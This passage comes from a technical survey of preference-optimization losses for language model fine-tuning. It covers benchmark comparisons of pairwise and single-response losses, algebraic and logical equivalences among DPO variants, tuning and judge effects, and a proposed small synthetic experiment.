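| DPO | Pairwise | 11.43 | 26.82 | 30.17 | 32.78 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.24 | 28.18 | 29.96 | 32.27 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.56 | 27.65 | 28.92 | 31.48 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.67 | 28.25 | 29.66 | 32.77 |
| Cal-DPO | Single-response | 10.62 | 23.19 | 29.36 | 30.97 |
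| NCA | Single-response | 10.33 | 23.21 | 28.61 | 30.79 |
| APO-Zero | Single-response | 10.36 | 23.15 | 28.37 | 30.81 |
| ASFT | Single-response | 10.63 | 20.82 | 29.03 | 30.78 |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a single-response loss has a separate term for each response. With Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise losses finished within 1.5 points of each other and led the others by 5.1 points on average. The same division appeared with Mistral 7B and the larger Qwen model, but it was weak or absent with the 3-billion-parameter Llama and the smaller Qwen. Summarizing Reddit posts was too easy to separate the losses, with seven of the eight winning more than 90 percent of comparisons.

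DPO's derivation assumes an optimal policy, unlike those of SimPO and ORPO, but this difference had no consistent effect on the results. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that assumption, because Gorbatovski and colleagues kept length normalization wherever the original method had it. SimPO and ORPO therefore differ from DPO in both length normalization and the use of a reference policy.

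### Why the pairwise losses end up so close

The best settings suggest an explanation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best β was 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO. With β = 0.003, DPO predicts that 73 percent of judges will prefer a response only once the two log ratios differ by 333. IPO's target for the same difference is 500. If training ended with a difference of 100, DPO's gradient weight on the pair would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.43, and IPO's would have fallen by a fifth. Each loss would still weight almost all pairs almost equally, so the two would produce nearly the same updates. The shape of the choice model's curve matters only when training makes the difference much larger.

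β is therefore a shared setting without a shared scale. SimPO's best β was 1.0 on Llama 3.1 8B and 20 on both Qwen models. Giving every loss the same value would have handicapped most of them.

### Comparing responses or grading them

The clearest evidence for the pairwise advantage comes from comparing losses that use the same score. ORPO (pairwise) and ASFT (single-response) both use log-odds, and ORPO led by 7.4 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 2.0 on Qwen 2.5 14B. On Qwen 2.5 14B, pairwise losses also beat single-response losses built from the same score, by 2.4 points with the score from AlphaPO and by 0.9 with the score from the forward-KL version of DPO.

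These last two tests put the single-response versions at a disadvantage. Both scores are always negative at the settings used, and the single-response loss uses zero as the border between good and bad, so it can never give a good response more than a 50 percent chance of being good. A pairwise loss doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the difference between scores.

Gorbatovski and colleagues give a related explanation for the gap. If the preferred response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1, lowering both by 2 leaves the logistic pairwise loss at 0.13 but reduces the single-response loss from 1.36 to 0.63. Single-response training therefore uses some of the network's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't change their order.

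They tested this with small networks of one to eight hidden units, repeating each setup 1,000 times. When the data contained no differences in score level between prompts, both types of loss were equally accurate. When they added such differences, pairwise losses were more accurate at intermediate sizes, and the gap closed once a network had more than four units. They conclude that the type of loss matters most for tasks of intermediate difficulty. But they have no separate measure of difficulty for the language models, so almost any pattern of gaps could fit this conclusion.

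KTO was not among the eight losses, but APO-Zero is a close substitute. Apart from a constant, it is KTO with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. In KTO's original tests, fixing the reference point at zero lowered accuracy. The gap in the table may therefore be due more to the missing reference point than to the use of single responses. PIPA's learned share of good responses suggests testing this by giving each prompt its own freely fitted offset, so that the loss no longer rewards shifting all of that prompt's scores together. If the explanation is right, the offset should remove most of the pairwise advantage.

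### How much supervised data the losses need

Because supervised fine-tuning was a separate first stage, the team could vary the amount of supervised data without changing the loss. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1 and 100 percent of UltraChat's 207,865 training examples, then applied each loss with the settings that had worked best on the full set. With 5 to 10 percent of the examples, the models reached at least 95 percent of the scores they got with the full set.

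Below 5 percent, DPO and IPO did better than the other pairwise losses. Both use a reference policy, which may stabilize training from a weak start. But the team did not retune the losses for the smaller sets, so SimPO and ORPO may simply have needed different settings there.

### When two losses are algebraically the same

Two losses can perform alike because they are the same formula in different notation. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, proposes a test for this, called Opal. It writes a loss as a function of a margin between two responses and checks three conditions:

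1. The margin is a difference between two scores, so the margins around any cycle of three responses add up to zero.
2. The weight on a pair depends only on the prompt.
3. The function applied to the margin always rises or always falls.

A loss that passes has a standard form, in which its scores are shifted to add up to zero for each prompt. Two losses are equivalent if their standard forms match. If a loss fails, Opal returns a numerical counterexample. Of 33 methods, 25 passed, and they reduced to 14 standard forms. DPO shares its form with nine other methods.

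Gaikwad's worked example of an equivalent pair is DPO and SPPO (self-play preference optimization), which comes from a two-player game. The two are equivalent in Gaikwad's sense, that they agree on which response should rank higher, but they are not the same loss. Gaikwad starts from a version of SPPO that is already pairwise, whose margin, like DPO's, is β times the difference between two log ratios. The published SPPO loss instead trains each response's log ratio toward its own target, so adding the same amount to both log ratios changes SPPO's loss but not DPO's. A safer example is the match noted earlier between DPO with a uniform reference policy and SimPO without length normalization or a margin.

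GRPO, the online reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, is not equivalent to DPO. It scores each response relative to the others sampled for the same prompt, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If a group contains only two responses, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, the margin between their scores is 2.0. Adding responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 reduces that margin to about 0.9. In DPO, the margin between two responses never depends on what else is in the batch. KTO doesn't meet this condition either, since its weight on a response depends on where the response lies relative to the reference point.

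The classification of IPO is inconsistent. Its squared loss falls until the margin reaches the target and then rises, which violates the third condition, yet IPO counts as passing. If the test ignored the shape of the loss, IPO would belong with DPO, because they use the same score. Gaikwad notes that even a correct match would not guarantee equal results, because losses with the same optimum can have different gradients on the way to it.

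### Losses as truth tables

*Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) compares the losses in more detail. It treats "y_w is a valid response" and "y_l is a valid response" as two statements, each true with the probability that the model gives that response. There are four cases: both responses are valid, only y_w is, only y_l is, or neither is. Many losses share the rule that y_l should be valid only if y_w is too, but they differ in which cases they count.

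Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for y_w and 0.3 for y_l. Treating the two as independent gives probabilities of 0.12 for both, 0.28 for only y_w, 0.18 for only y_l and 0.42 for neither. The table omits the losses' supervised terms.

| Loss | Cases for y_w | Cases against y_w | Share for y_w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Preference Optimization | Both; only y_w | Both; only y_l | 0.57 |
| ORPO | Only y_w | Only y_l | 0.61 |
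| Raise y_w and lower y_l separately | Only y_w | The other three | 0.28 |
| The shared rule alone | All except only y_l | Only y_l | 0.82 |

At β = 1, each loss is the negative logarithm of the last column. ORPO thus differs from Contrastive Preference Optimization only in that it leaves out the case where both responses are valid. Without length normalization, this difference would disappear for long responses, because a probability of e^(−150) makes the chance that both are valid negligible. It matters only because ORPO uses average token probabilities, which are much larger.

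Adding a reference policy is a separate change. Subtracting the policy's log ratio from the score turns Contrastive Preference Optimization into DPO, and turns ORPO into a loss that nobody had proposed. Richardson and colleagues can therefore change one assumption at a time on paper, but going from DPO to the published ORPO changes the cases counted, the reference policy, the length normalization and the supervised term all at once.

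DPO uses four probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference, which gives 16 cases. Each case can count for y_w, against it, both ways or not at all, so there are 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, possible losses. The logic describes how these losses relate to each other but doesn't predict which ones train well, because it leaves out the optimizer and the shape of the loss.

### Default settings across model sizes

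*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) includes all four losses (DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO) in its comparison. The experiments used Qwen 2.5 Instruct models and preference pairs that the models generated from GSM8K's training problems. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's test problems.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.56% | 31.16% | 75.82% |
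| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.97% | 54.36% | 76.42% |
| DPO | 33.97% | 49.08% | 83.85% |
| IPO | 34.50% | 52.24% | 81.35% |
| KTO | 33.81% | 51.15% | 80.21% |
| SimPO | 26.08% | 38.67% | 85.82% |

SimPO goes from last to first as the model grows. Much of this reversal, which Li attributes to model size, comes from the format of the answers, because the scoring rule required a fixed format. Under a more lenient rule, SimPO's accuracy at 7 billion parameters falls by 4.9 points and that of supervised fine-tuning rises by 3.9, which reduces the gap from 9.4 points to about 0.6.

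SimPO's poor results on the smaller models are probably weak evidence about its derivation. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which requires the preferred response to lead by 5 in average log-probability per token, so its typical token would have to be about 150 times as probable as the rejected response's. The settings that Meng and colleagues used for Mistral 7B require a lead of 0.8.

In a second experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each. After a correction for the number of tests, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. ORPO had the largest lead over DPO, at 4.1 points. The other variants may still differ from DPO, because a variant whose results varied as much between seeds as DPO's would have needed a lead of about 6 points to be significant. A bug also fed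 the data to many runs in the same order, so the seeds were not always independent repetitions. Li fixed the bug and retrained the model with the main losses, and the 1.5B column above shows those results.

The losses also differed far less outside the training task. On MATH, a set of harder problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored between 26.5 and 27.0 percent, and SimPO came second.

### The same loss with fresher responses

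A comparison can also hold the loss fixed and vary one of its assumptions. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the source of the responses in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and changed how often the model that writes the responses received the newest weights: never in offline training and after every step in online training. GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval 2 answers.

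| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO, update every 100 steps | 58.9% | not tested |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| Online GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Training on fresh responses added 5 points in mathematics and 23 in chat, far more than any change of pairwise loss did in the matched tests. Occasional updates were enough for most of the gain. DPO and GRPO had similar results despite their algebraic differences, so a proof that two losses differ doesn't imply that their results will differ.

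Factors other than coverage also contributed to the size of the chat gain. The chat runs went through the same 1,000 prompts dozens of times, and only the online versions received new responses on each pass. Some runs also updated the reference policy along with the model that wrote the responses, which changes a second part of the DPO formula.

### Tuning, judges and bundled changes

Even the matched study did not tune every loss equally. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried one learning rate for SimPO and up to four for other losses. Picking the best run also favors losses with erratic results. ORPO's best run had the highest win rate, 28.25 percent, but its three best runs averaged 25.67, below DPO's 26.16. The searches differed more in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025), where IPO had four candidate values of τ while KTO's two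 weights stayed at 1. Hu and colleagues point out that KTO and SimPO benefit from having extra hyperparameters to tune.

The choice of judge can affect win rates more than the choice of loss. When an older version of GPT-4 replaced GPT-4o as the judge in Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, online DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 62.8 to 83.1 percent. Answer length is another known source of error. The reward model that ranked the training responses in those tests scored long answers higher, so answers grew during training, and the team chose checkpoints by reward per unit of length to limit the effect. In the comparison of eight losses, the pairwise lead on Llama 3.1 8B was 7.4 points before AlpacaEval's length correction and 5.1 after it. The lead was smaller on the mathematics tests, which avoid this problem.

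The effect of a single change is harder to isolate when losses differ in several ways. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes α-DPO, a loss with a setting that moves it from SimPO at 0 to DPO at 1. DPO and SimPO differ in their reference policy, length normalization and margin, so a better score at 0.5 would not show which of these was responsible. Neither matched comparison included AuxDPO or TBPO, whose reported gains over DPO come from their developers' own tests.

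### A test that changes only the order

None of these studies changes the order of the assumptions while keeping the assumptions the same. A researcher could do this with a small artificial task. If each response has three tokens from a vocabulary of 20, there are 8,000 possible responses per prompt, few enough for a computer to add up their probabilities exactly, without sampling. The researcher would choose a true reward for each response and use the Bradley-Terry model to compute the judges' preference probabilities from those rewards.

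One network then minimizes the DPO loss on these probabilities, which amounts to solving for the optimum first and limiting the policy class afterward. A second, identical network limits the policy class first by directly maximizing the KL-regularized objective, using a free score for each response fitted to the same probabilities. Both networks use the same β, reference policy and pairs, and train until they stop improving. Each is scored by the KL-regularized objective under the true reward, so no judge is involved.

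The first run should let the policy set the probability of each response freely. Both orders must then reach the same policy, and if they don't, something other than the order differs between them. With smaller networks, the two orders should reach different policies, as in the earlier example with two prompts. Changing how often each pair occurs should then change only the DPO result. If the researcher also limits the fitted scores to those the policy can express, the advantage of limiting the class first should disappear, because in theory it comes from the reward model's extra freedom.

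The same task can test the order of steps for tokens by comparing a loss that adds the token scores before applying Bradley-Terry with one that applies Bradley-Terry at each token, using exact partition functions instead of TBPO's estimates.

With a full-sized language model, the second network would need reinforcement learning, which introduces its own optimization errors. Training small add-on networks of several sizes would help distinguish these errors from the effect of the order of assumptions. A difference caused by the order should shrink as the add-on network grows and the policy class widens, but an optimization error might not.
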